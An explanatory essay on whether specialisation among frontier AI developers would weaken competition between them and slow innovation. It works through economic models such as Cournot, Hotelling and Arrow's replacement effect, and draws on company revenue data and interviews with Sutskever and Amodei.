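# Specialisation among frontier AI developers: would it reduce competition, and does competition drive innovation?

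## What frontier developers sell and what it means for them to compete

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their models are general, so the same one can draft a letter, write software, check a contract and plan a holiday. But each model has its own capability profile, meaning its relative strengths across tasks rather than its overall level. Each company also earns its money from a different mix of customers.

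Some observers expect these differences to widen. A developer specialises when it concentrates its investment and sales on some uses of AI, and so becomes better than its rivals at those and worse at others. Would such specialisation reduce competition between developers? Would less competition slow innovation? These are separate questions, because the answer to one could be yes and the answer to the other no. Innovation here includes cheaper models as well as more capable ones. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its Claude Opus 5.5 model had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, as Rijo reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

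### How developers earn money

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Most frontier developers keep the parameters of their best models private, run the models in data centres and charge for access.

The simplest way developers charge is a monthly subscription to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Since February 2026 OpenAI has also shown advertisements in ChatGPT. In August the company said its advertising business was on track for $1 billion a year in sales, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about a fortieth of OpenAI's total annual sales at the third-quarter rate.

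Businesses that build their own software on a model usually buy metered access instead. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the developer bills the business per token, a fragment of text about as long as a syllable. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large models, reports that in November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens that GPT-4o generated.

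Agents have increased the number of tokens that customers pay for. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using other software as it goes, and every step consumes tokens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plans, writes, tests and corrects programs. By February 2026 its annualised sales had passed $2.5 billion, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest driver of the company's growth. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which does similar multi-step work for office staff who do not program.

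Developers also sell to large organisations, which buy access for their employees, large volumes of metered use, or both. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). But the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Rijo also reports that users of the enterprise product who do not write code bring in under $75 a month on average.

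Nolan also reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. All three compete with Anthropic for users, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in Anthropic. The developers are therefore not wholly separate firms, and a customer who picks Claude over Gemini is not a complete loss to Google.

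### Why training weighs so heavily

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training, which produces the general model, is a large fixed cost that the developer pays once, however many people use the model. Fine-tuning adds a much smaller fixed cost for each area the model is adapted to. Running the model for customers is a variable cost that is low for each request.

Computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and by another estimate, spending on computing for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year. If that pace held, computing for an equivalent system in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. That figure is an extrapolation and doesn't come from any developer's published accounts. It also excludes the trial runs that come before the final one.

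The effect on prices is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose training costs $4 billion and serving costs $2 per million tokens. The average cost of a million tokens is then

average cost = $4 billion ÷ (millions of tokens sold) + $2.

A developer that sells 500 million such units has an average cost of $10 per unit, while one that sells 4 billion has an average cost of $3, so size is a large advantage. Breadth is also an advantage, since one general model can serve many industries, each of which helps to pay for it.

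Suppose two developers offer models that buyers regard as identical. Either can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so they undercut each other until the price reaches $2. At that price, neither recovers any of the $4 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra judged the market of 2024 to be close to it, noting that many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. A developer can escape this position by making its model either better than the others or different from them.

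Low running costs per request can still add up to a very large bill. Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power worth roughly $800 billion in total, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026). That computing power has to cover serving as well as training, and Anthropic must pay for it whether or not it attracts enough customers.

### The market in late 2026

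Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, above all those that write software. More than 80% of its revenue came from enterprises when it filed draft papers for its stock market listing in June, as MediaPost reported in *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Its public following is relatively small. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini.

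OpenAI built its business on selling ChatGPT to the general public, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now supply the bulk of its revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, after new models, steep price cuts and a turn towards agents. Anthropic took in about $17 billion, up around 47%. Both sets of figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which adds that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. The gap between them is therefore only a rough measure of their relative size.

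Google is harder to classify because it does not sell its models mainly as a separate product. It includes much of its AI for businesses in Google Cloud and its office software, Google Workspace, and it reaches the public through search and smartphones. It also designs its own chips. In the opinion piece *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) argues from this that Google and Anthropic are now the only real contenders. The piece bases its case against OpenAI on the company's losses and access to capital. OpenAI and Anthropic had about the same sales growth in the third quarter.

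Other companies play a smaller part in the frontier market than these three. Pejic says that Microsoft and Amazon work largely with other companies' models, and that Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok lack weight in the market. Such rankings go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Axios reported in *AI's endless game of thrones* that the lead had passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic in well under a year, and that OpenAI was already closing the gap again.

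Open-weight models compete differently from closed ones. Outsiders can download their trained parameters and run the models themselves, so users pay for computing but often pay the developer nothing. Meta released Llama this way in 2023. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta made its money from advertising and had little to lose by giving a model away, and that its early models were too far behind the frontier to sell. By November 2024, several open-weight models had overtaken the original GPT-4, which had led the field a year earlier. Llama later declined, but whenever any open-weight model is good enough for a task, developers of closed models cannot charge much more for that task than the customer would pay to run the free model.

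### Different, better, or interchangeable

Economists distinguish two ways products can differ. Under horizontal differentiation, different buyers prefer different products even when the prices are equal. An office that keeps all its documents in Google Workspace may prefer Gemini, which is already there, while a software company offered the same price may prefer Claude Code. Under vertical differentiation, the products differ in quality, and every buyer prefers the same one at equal prices. OpenAI's successive versions of GPT-4 come close to this. By late 2024, the current version gave better answers than the original, ran more than three times as fast and could take in sixteen times as much text, so probably no buyer would have chosen the original at the same price.

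Substitutability is how readily buyers switch from one product to another when price or quality changes. The usual measure is cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in one product's sales divided by the percentage change in the other product's price. If OpenAI cut its prices by 10% and this caused Anthropic to lose 5% of its sales, the elasticity would be 0.5. If no customers switched, the elasticity would be zero and the two companies would not be competing on price, even if their products looked alike.

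Average test scores are a poor guide to whether buyers see two models as substitutes. Korinek and Vipra called the leading models of 2024 close substitutes because their scores were close on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. The top model was expected to beat the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. But two models can tie overall because they are about equally good at every request, or because one wins 90% of the programming requests and the other wins 90% of an equal number of writing requests. In the second case the models are highly specialised, and a programmer would not readily swap one for the other. Scores for each kind of task would help distinguish the two cases, and the behaviour of buyers would help more.

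Business customers told Axios that they avoid long commitments to any one model, and technology executives at several Wall Street banks said they wanted to offer their staff a choice. Using models from several developers at the same time is known as multi-homing, and it does not always mean that the buyer treats the models as substitutes. A bank does treat them as substitutes if it sends each request to whichever model is cheapest that week, but not if it gives all its programming to one and all its document review to another.

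### Rivalry over products and rivalry over research

Developers compete in two ways, and the dispute is about whether one can fade while the other continues. In product rivalry, they compete for the same buyers on price and quality, as OpenAI did with its price cuts in 2026. In R&D rivalry, they compete to develop the next improvement first, and this can continue between firms that share few buyers today.

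If Anthropic sold only to programmers and OpenAI only to the general public, a price cut by one would take no customers from the other, and their products would barely compete. Yet each would still have reason to watch the other's research. Pre-training is common to all uses and fine-tuning is comparatively cheap, so a developer with a much better general model could enter the other's field without starting again. The strength of this threat depends on how cheap fine-tuning remains. Korinek and Vipra warned that it could become more expensive, because it needs labelled data suited to the purpose. If programming and conversation came to require quite different data and training, the two companies might stop watching each other.

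Anthropic's prospectus contains an example of R&D rivalry. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This fear has little to do with which customers each developer has now, so a developer that shared no customers with its rivals could have it too.

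Companies can also compete fiercely on price without doing any research to improve what they sell, as when several of them host the same open-weight model. The intensity of price competition is therefore weak evidence of how much research companies are doing.

There are three competing positions on where specialisation would lead. The first is that specialised developers would each hold a niche whose buyers have no good alternative, and would stop competing directly. The second is that close competition keeps research budgets high, and that a developer has less reason to improve its models if it has a secure lead, meaning one it expects to keep for a long time even if it invests less. The third is that profits and size sustain research better than close competition does.

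## The case that specialised developers would stop being direct rivals

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the research company Safe Superintelligence, predicted that AI companies would end up in separate niches. He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why the gains from a very capable AI would not all go to the company that built it first. Sutskever meant this as reassurance that many companies would share the gains, not as a warning about weak competition, although separate niches could weaken it.

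### Sutskever's argument from accumulated learning

Sutskever had in mind a future system that learns a job by doing it, as a new employee does. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

In the past, he argued, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar, and their competition pushed prices down. He expected this to happen again with the new learners. But he thought that once several companies had them, the companies would compete by specialising. One would become much better than the rest at some complicated area of economic activity, another would lead in a different area, and a third would be very good at litigation.

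Patel objected that a system able to learn like a person could learn litigation too. Sutskever agreed, but said that the company already in that niche would have "accumulated learning" from a great deal of computing power and experience, and that a rival would not want to learn the same things from the beginning.

A rival might sensibly stay out of a field that another company has already mastered, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it costs $5 billion to master litigation, and a sole supplier then earns $2 billion a year above its serving costs. A second company could spend another $5 billion to match the first. If law firms then saw the two models as identical, the price would fall to the cost of serving, and the second company would never recover its investment. The first company would lose its profits too, but leaving wouldn't recover the $5 billion it had already spent,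 so it would have no reason to go. The second company would do better to spend its money on a field that nobody has mastered.

Specialised developers would stop being direct rivals only if catching up were expensive. Sutskever's argument therefore holds only if methods spread easily between companies but experience does not. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026), Garicano and Saa-Requejo discuss the precedent of Google, which beat Microsoft in search partly because more searches improved its results and better results attracted more searches. They think something similar could happen in coding. In many other fields, though, the data that would improve a model sits on the customer's servers, and contracts usually bar the developer from training on it. Law firms guard their clients' papers closely, so developers may find it hard to accumulate learning in litigation.

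Patel also objected that companies can specialise in different areas only if several of them have the general learner at about the same time. If one company gets it first, it could put a copy to work on every job in the economy. Earlier in the interview, he had suggested that such copies could pool what they learned, which human workers cannot do. Sutskever called the objection valid and said only that he had a strong intuition that things would go differently in practice.

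That leaves the central step of the argument without much support. One could argue in its favour that computing power is scarce, so even the first company must choose which jobs to learn, and latecomers may find good ones still free. Pooling weakens the case for specialisation. If experience of contract law makes accountancy cheaper to learn, the company that already does the most jobs can add the next one at the lowest cost. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) presents a formal model that allows for both outcomes. In that model, similar production methods lead to similar models, while lasting cost differences lead to specialisation.

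Sutskever did not think the models of 2025 had reached this stage. He said they were much alike because developers pre-trained them on the same data. Their differences came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If progress stalled, he expected the companies' products to look very similar. The companies might have enormous revenue but little profit, because they would have to work hard to stand out.

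### Amodei's argument from the number of firms

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason to expect softer competition. He was answering a question about how AI developers would ever make a profit, and he had an obvious interest in a hopeful answer.

Amodei compared the industry to cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" large providers. Entering that market takes so much money and skill that few companies try. A newcomer with $100 billion to spend would also reduce the profits that attracted it. Cloud providers therefore earn moderate margins, even though their services are similar. Amodei expected AI models to differ more than cloud services do. He said Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, including different types of coding.

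He expected companies to keep competing to raise their research budgets, and one that stopped training new models to fall behind and lose its customers. He therefore forecast softer rivalry over products alongside strong rivalry in R&D. This doesn't require separate niches, since the three or four companies he describes could go on selling to the same buyers.

Amodei called this outcome a Cournot equilibrium, after the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Cournot's model each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other firms' quantities as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the total. Suppose that price is 5 minus the total quantity Q, and that each unit costs 2 to serve. A firm that sells q units earns

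profit = (5 − Q − 2) × q = (3 − Q) × q.

Selling slightly more brings in the margin, 3 − Q, on the extra units but lowers the price on all q units. The firm stops expanding when the two effects balance, at 3 − Q = q. With n identical firms, Q = nq, so

q = 3 ÷ (n + 1) and price = 2 + 3 ÷ (n + 1).

The price would be 3.50 with one firm, 3.00 with two and 2.75 with three. Each of the three firms would earn about 0.56 above its serving costs, and a fourth firm would cut that to 0.36 each. If training a model costs 0.50, three firms can survive but a fourth would lose money. This is roughly the situation Amodei described.

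Amodei used the term loosely, however. He said that three firms acting independently and rationally would not end up with zero margins. That is true if they choose quantities. If they choose prices, sell identical models and can serve everyone who asks, the result is Bertrand competition and a price of 2, even with only two firms. Differences between models can also protect margins, but Amodei conflated this with Cournot's result, which doesn't depend on such differences.

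A reasonable repair for the argument comes from *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983), which models firms that build capacity first and set prices afterwards. Under mild assumptions about demand, the outcome is the same as in Cournot competition, because a firm gains nothing by undercutting its rivals if it can't serve the extra customers. AI developers order computing power well ahead of demand. But Amodei also explained that when demand exceeds the forecast, serving customers leaves less computing power for research. A developer can therefore move computing power from training to serving, so its capacity is less fixed than this model assumes.

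Narayanan and Kapur reject Amodei's conclusion for models sold on their own. They argue in *Up the Stack* (2026) that frontier models are largely interchangeable, that developers face similar costs and that any shortage of computing power is temporary, so competition will push the price of tokens towards the cost of producing them. They also explain cloud margins differently, arguing that cloud companies protected themselves with managed services, charges for moving data out and agreements that commit customers to future spending. They expect AI developers to do the same by selling products that customers find hard to leave. Competition for existing customers could then weaken even if the models remained interchangeable.

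Patel objected that a company's margin is limited by how good the alternative is. He argued that a developer earns money because it has a frontier model, so it would have to keep making progress forever to keep its profits. He added that advances in AI methods spread unusually quickly. Amodei disagreed that endless progress was necessary, citing entry costs and the differences between models. He accepted that the barriers to entry might fall if AI systems could build new AI systems by themselves, but he thought they would then fall across the whole economy.

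The objection is correct if models differ only vertically. If they also differ horizontally, the model a novelist prefers may be a poor substitute for the one a programmer uses. Two developers can then both earn a margin without either being ahead overall. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) argues that a provider without the most capable language model can still attract substantial demand at a price above cost.

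### Two developers on a line

Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) introduced the standard way to work out how much product differences protect sellers from competition. It places two sellers on a line and has buyers pay for transport. For AI, the line can represent the kind of work a buyer does, from pure programming at the left end to pure writing at the right, and the transport cost can represent the loss from using a less suitable model.

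Developer A sits at the left end of the line and developer B at the right. Buyers are spread evenly between them, and each buys one unit or nothing. A perfectly suited model is worth 5 to a buyer and costs 2 to serve. A model's value to a buyer falls in proportion to the distance between them, by t over the full length of the line. A higher t means more specialised models.

Let x be a buyer's distance from A, as a fraction of the line. The buyer gains 5 − pA − tx by choosing A and 5 − pB − t(1 − x) by choosing B, where pA and pB are the prices. The two gains are equal at

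x = ½ + (pB − pA) ÷ 2t.

Everyone to the left of this point buys from A, so x is also A's share of the market. If A raises its price by a small amount, it earns that much more from each of its x customers. It also loses 1 ÷ 2t customers for each unit of price, and with each of them a margin of pA − 2. A's best price balances the two, so x = (pA − 2) ÷ 2t. B is in the same position, which means that the prices are equal and each developer serves half the market. Putting x = ½ into the equation gives

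price = 2 + t and profit for each developer = t ÷ 2.

At t = 0, the models are identical, the price is 2 and no developer makes a profit. At t = 1, the price is 3 and each developer earns 0.50. At t = 2, the price is 4 and each earns 1.00.

The formula stops working beyond t = 2. At that point a buyer in the middle pays 4 and loses 1 to mismatch, which uses up the whole value of 5. As t rises from 2 to 3, the developers lower their prices to keep the middle buyers. Once t passes 3, they earn more by losing some of those buyers than by cutting prices further.

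At t = 4, A sells only to buyers for whom 5 − p − 4x is at least zero, a share of (5 − p) ÷ 4. Its profit is (p − 2) × (5 − p) ÷ 4, which is greatest at a price of 3.50, halfway between 2 and 5. A then serves three-eighths of buyers and earns 1.50 × 0.375, or about 0.56. B does the same at its own end. The remaining quarter of buyers, whose work mixes programming and writing, buy nothing.

| Cost of full mismatch (t) | Price | Profit of each developer | Buyers served | Sales the rival loses if one developer cuts its price by 1% |
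|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | All | All |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 | All | 3% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | All | 2% |
| 4 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 75% | None |

At t = 4 the developers are separate local monopolies. Neither can take a customer from the other, but both charge less than at t = 2, where they compete for the buyers in the middle. Ending rivalry doesn't always raise prices, because a monopolist still has to charge a price its own customers will pay, and a badly suited model isn't worth much to them. Prices are still higher than they would be if the models were similar, and buyers with mixed needs find neither model worth buying.

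The fall in price from 4.00 to 3.50 depends on holding the value of a perfectly suited model at 5, but a developer that concentrates on one field should become better at it. Suppose specialisation raises that value to 7 and the mismatch cost to 6. A middle buyer still values either model at 4, as in the t = 2 case. The developers are again isolated, but each now charges 4.50, and a sixth of buyers go unserved. So whether isolation raises prices depends on how much better the specialised models are in their own fields.

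Isolated developers no longer compete with each other, but they still compete with open-weight models, which limit the prices they can charge. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the $25 that Anthropic charged for a million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model at the time. In the earlier example, with a value of 5 and a mismatch cost of 4, if any buyer can get a net benefit of 1 from a cheap open-weight model, the price of the specialised models falls from 3.50 to 3.00 and half of all buyers choose the open-weight one.

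### Why developers might choose to differ

So far the developers' positions on the line have been fixed. In practice a developer can choose what to be good at, and may choose to differ from its rivals to avoid a price war.

Hotelling expected the reverse, that sellers would move towards the middle of the line to win more customers. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979), d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse found a flaw in his reasoning. When the sellers are too close together, no pair of prices is stable, because each seller can gain by undercutting the other and taking the whole market.

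They then changed one assumption, letting the cost of mismatch grow with the square of the distance, so that a large mismatch matters disproportionately more than a small one. With this change, stable prices exist wherever the sellers stand, and each seller earns the most by moving as far as possible from the other.

Their formulas show why. With a full mismatch cost of 1 and a serving cost of 2, as before, developers at opposite ends each charge 3.00, serve half the market and earn 0.50. If A broadens its model and moves a quarter of the way towards B, its share rises to 54%, but B cuts its price in response to the closer competition, and A has to cut its own to 2.81. A's profit falls to 0.44 despite the extra customers, and B's falls to about 0.32. A developer that understood this would stay specialised even if broadening its model were free.

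The result depends on that one assumption. With the original proportional costs, a seller gains by moving inwards, as long as stable prices exist. It is also unclear what the line should represent for AI models, and *Demand for LLMs* lists the dimensions on which they differ as an open question. Most products have many attributes, and *The Max Min Principle of Product Differentiation* points out that sellers who avoid making identical products need not make them as different as possible. Two developers might differ sharply in how their coding agents work and be almost the same in everything else.

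Firms have a similar incentive to differ in quality. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, analysed firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. All buyers prefer higher quality, but richer buyers will pay more for it. If two firms enter, one chooses the highest quality available and the other chooses a lower one. Both make a profit, but the higher-quality firm earns more. The lower-quality firm also gains when the leader improves, because the two then compete less on price.

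With three or more firms, this arrangement breaks down. Each firm tries to avoid having the worst product, so all of them end up at the top quality and profits fall to zero. If entry costs anything, only two firms enter. This limit need not apply to AI, which has three leading companies, because it comes from the narrow range of incomes that Shaked and Sutton assumed. A wider range leaves room for more firms, and buyers of AI range from students on free accounts to banks. The model also assumes that higher quality costs nothing up to a fixed ceiling, which is very far from the economics of training a frontier model.

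All these models depend on firms committing to a position before they set prices. If A can become good at writing within a few months, B has little reason to count on A staying with programming. The accumulated learning Sutskever describes, if it exists, would commit developers to their specialities, because a developer can't quickly reproduce another company's years of experience.

### Why rivals might leave each other's strongholds alone

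Developers could also stay out of each other's markets because they fear retaliation. Suppose Anthropic is strongest in programming and OpenAI in consumer chat, and each could enter the other's field. If OpenAI cut its prices for programmers, Anthropic could respond with a cheap consumer product. Each company might therefore decide that competing in the other's field is not worthwhile.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, showed that contact in several markets helps firms to hold back in this way when the markets differ. Contact alone is not enough, because a firm that expects retaliation everywhere may as well attack everywhere at once. Suppose that breaking a truce in either of two markets would gain a firm 10 now, but would cost it 14 in later profits in the first market and only 8 in the second. Taken separately, the truce holds in the first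 market and fails in the second. If a breach in either market ends the truce in both, the firm compares a total gain of 20 with a total loss of 22 and keeps the truce in both. If both markets were like the second, the firm would gain 20 and lose only 16, so linking them would not preserve the truce.

Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, extended this analysis to firms that stay out of each other's markets entirely. Suppose two developers each have a field to themselves and earn 10 a year. Entering the other's field has a one-off cost of 1, and two firms sharing a field earn 4 each a year. A developer that enters the other's field gains 3 in the first year. The other developer enters its field in return from the second year, so the first then earns 8 a year instead of 10. Under Byford and Gans's formula, the developers stay out of each other's fields if they value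 a dollar next year at 60 cents or more today.

The more fiercely two firms would compete in a shared field, the easier it is for them to stay in separate ones. If sharing a field would earn them only 1.50 each, a firm that enters the other's field gains 0.50 once and loses 7 a year from then on. Both will then stay in their own fields if they value next year's dollar at 7 cents or more. Interchangeable models would make any shared field unprofitable, so the AI developers with the most similar abilities could have the strongest reason to avoid each other. So even if developers sell in separate fields, their models may not have become specialised.

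In the same model, it is also always an equilibrium for every firm to enter every market, and the theory doesn't determine whether firms will do that or stay apart. OpenAI's move into business sales, where Anthropic earns most of its money, looks more like full competition. The threat of retaliation also depends on developers expecting the future to resemble the present. A developer that expects a decisive technical lead within two years has less to fear from a price war in the third year.

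Byford and Gans describe a court case involving small newspapers in South Australia. When the publisher of *The River News* began selling in the town of Mannum, a competitor, Rural Press, drafted a letter hinting that it might expand into new areas too. The publisher withdrew from Mannum, and the courts found that the two companies had made an anti-competitive agreement and fined them both. Without the letter, the case would have been much harder to prove. In 2007 the US Supreme Court considered a complaint that regional telephone companies had illegally stayed out of each other's territories, and held that their reluctance to compete with each other was not necessarily a conspiracy.

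## The case that competition sustains R&D and a secure lead weakens it

A developer with no competitors in its field could afford a lot of research but might gain little from it, because most buyers of its improved model would already be paying for the old one. The American economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and people who think competition drives innovation still begin with it.

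### Arrow's replacement effect

Suppose an incumbent developer earns 10 a year from its present model and would earn 16 as the sole owner of a better one. If it faces no rival, developing the better model would gain it only 6, because the new profit would replace the old. An outsider that developed the better model would earn just 7, because it would have to compete against the incumbent's old one, but the whole 7 would be a gain because the outsider earns nothing now. If the research cost 6.50, only the outsider would do it.

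In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what a cost-cutting invention earns for a monopolist that alone can invent with what it earns for an inventor who licenses it to competing firms. In the Cournot example, where the price is 5 minus the quantity sold and each unit costs 2 to serve, suppose an invention cuts that cost to 1.90. Competing firms sell 3 units at a price of 2, so the inventor can charge a royalty of 0.10 on each and earn 0.30. A monopolist sells only 1.5 units, and the invention raises its profit from 2.25 to about 2.40. It gains about half as much as the inventor because it sells about half as much. With larger inventions, the gap between their gains widens and can become as large as the monopolist's original profit.

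Arrow used "monopoly" to mean a market with barriers to entry. He considered a market closer to competitive if a firm owed its position to an earlier innovation and newcomers could still challenge it with their own. His argument about monopoly might therefore apply to a developer whose years of accumulated learning keep others out of its field, but not to one that leads by a few months.

Arrow conceded that a monopolist might keep more of the benefit of its inventions, because fewer firms could copy them. He thought this was the only reason to expect monopoly to give the stronger incentive. *Product Innovation Incentives* identifies another, which applies when the invention is a new product that differs from the old one. In the example, the outsider's gain of 7 depends on how the incumbent prices its old model. If the incumbent cut that price and left the outsider with 5, the incumbent would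 have more to gain from the invention, at 6, because a firm that owns both models doesn't have to undercut itself.

The incumbent's gain of 6 also depends on nobody else developing the better model. If a rival might develop it, the incumbent could lose part of the 10 it already earns, so it has more reason to develop the model itself. Supporters of competition can accept this, since the added incentive comes from the threat of a rival.

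### Level firms, leaders and followers

Arrow's comparison between monopoly and competition doesn't quite fit specialisation, which would leave several developers in business with less similar products. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) studied a closer case in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, measuring competition by how substitutable firms' products are.

Two of them, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, later shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). In their 1992 model, only outsiders innovated, so competition reduced the reward for success and slowed growth. In the 2001 model, firms that already earn profits can innovate. Such a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profits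 with and without the innovation, and competition can increase that difference even while it lowers profits overall.

The model has many industries with two firms in each. A successful project cuts a firm's costs by one step. The two firms are either level or one is ahead. A follower can draw level with a single success, however far behind it is, but it must draw level before it can overtake the leader. Research becomes more expensive the faster a firm tries to do it, so each firm chooses an effort in proportion to what success would be worth.

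Aghion and colleagues describe substitutability with a number, α, which runs from 0, where a firm's profit doesn't depend on its costs at all, to 1, where the products are identical. If buyers spend a total of 1 in the industry, each of two level firms earns

profit = (1 − α) ÷ (2 − α).

That is a half when α is 0, a third when α is 0.5 and zero when α is 1. A leader is hurt much less by closer competition and can benefit from it, because it takes customers from the follower more easily. The invented profits below follow this pattern.

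| | Close substitutes | Differentiated products |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when one step behind | 0 | 3 |
| Profit when level | 2 | 6 |
| Profit when one step ahead | 10 | 11 |
| Gain from catching up | 2 | 3 |
| Gain from moving ahead | 8 | 5 |

Level firms earn less when their products are close substitutes, but they gain more by moving ahead (8 instead of 5). Because of this escape-competition effect, two developers with interchangeable models and thin margins would have a stronger reason to build something better than two that each earn comfortable margins in their own speciality.

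On the same numbers, however, a follower that catches up gains only 2 if its product is a close substitute, because a price war begins as soon as it draws level, compared with 3 if the products are differentiated. Close competition can therefore discourage followers from trying to catch up, and whether it speeds up research overall depends on how often firms are level.

To see why, let a be the average number of successes a year for each level firm, and c the number for a follower. In the simplest version of the model a leader can't extend its lead, so only level firms advance the technology. Over a long period an industry must return to being level as often as it leaves that state. If it is level for a share L of the time, then 2aL = c(1 − L), which gives

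L = c ÷ (2a + c) and advances per year = 2a × L.

Suppose each unit of gain leads to 0.1 successes a year. Then a is 0.8 and c is 0.2 with close substitutes, while a is 0.5 and c is 0.3 with differentiated products. If copying the leader lets followers catch up one extra time a year on average, c rises by 1 in both cases.

| | Close substitutes | Differentiated products |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent level, without imitation | 11% | 23% |
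| Advances per decade, without imitation | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Time spent level, with imitation | 43% | 57% |
| Advances per decade, with imitation | 6.9 | 5.7 |

Without imitation, the differentiated firms make faster progress. The close competitors work harder when they are level, but one firm is ahead almost nine-tenths of the time, and the other makes little effort to catch up. Imitation brings them level often enough for their greater effort to speed up overall progress. Patel pointed out that AI methods spread unusually quickly, so frontier developers may be nearer to the case with imitation.

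These sums leave out what firms expect to happen later. A follower that draws level gains a chance to lead as well as its first year's profit. But imitation makes a lead less valuable, and with enough of it firms stop doing research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a milder effect in a model of AI developers. If all of them published their findings at once, they would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. In the same model, the share of computing power that each developer devotes to research can also fall as more developers join the race.

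Aghion and colleagues solved their full model by computer and found that closer competition usually raised growth, right up to the point where firms sold identical products. Closer competition eventually reduced growth only when each innovation was very large and imitation was limited. They set those cases aside because innovations that large would not fit the facts about growth and research spending.

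AI may be harder to set aside. In their baseline, which is roughly matched to the post-war American economy, each step cuts costs by about 12%. The 40% fall in cost per task that Anthropic reported measures what customers pay, not what Anthropic spends, but it suggests that steps in AI can be much larger than the baseline.

In an extension of the model, catching up becomes harder the further behind a follower is, and closer competition then reduces growth in a wider range of cases. In Sutskever's argument about accumulated learning, the difficulty of catching up is what would make developers specialise. That difficulty would therefore also weaken this argument for close competition.

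How often AI developers are level depends on whether one compares them overall or in a particular use. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds that more developers are close together at the frontier, although each keeps its own relative strengths. If buyers choose a model separately for each use, developers that tie overall may rarely be level in any one use, and the discouragement of followers matters more.

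Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, objects to treating less differentiation as more competition, at least as a guide for competition policy. Significant innovations often make a product more distinct from its rivals, and a competition authority can block a merger but can't make products more alike. Shapiro also criticises a later version of the step-by-step model for its strong assumptions. It assumes two firms with identical products and no new entrants, and the follower can't overtake the leader with a riskier method. Nor can the follower try a different kind of product, which a specialised AI developer might well do.

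### From economic theory to AI policy

Shapiro prefers to ask how many profitable sales a firm could win or protect by offering customers something better. On this view, a market with only three developers can be highly competitive if the one with the best model quickly gains customers.

Fierce competition after an innovation can still make the innovation unprofitable. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, accepts this but argues that it is no reason to doubt the value of antitrust enforcement for innovation. Firms try harder to innovate when they are racing to develop the same product or competing to sell an existing one, and less hard when they expect whatever they invent to face strong competition. Research therefore benefits most from strong rivalry before an innovation and somewhat weaker rivalry afterwards.

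Corrigan (2025) applies the case for competition to AI in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. Corrigan argues that established companies have little motive to pursue disruptive inventions if no rival can take their customers, and that they may keep such inventions off the market.

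His main historical example is AT&T, which had a monopoly on US long-distance calls. Its research arm, Bell Labs, developed the answering machine and the speakerphone, but AT&T held them back for fear of damaging its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the company license more than 7,800 patents for free. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose by 15%.

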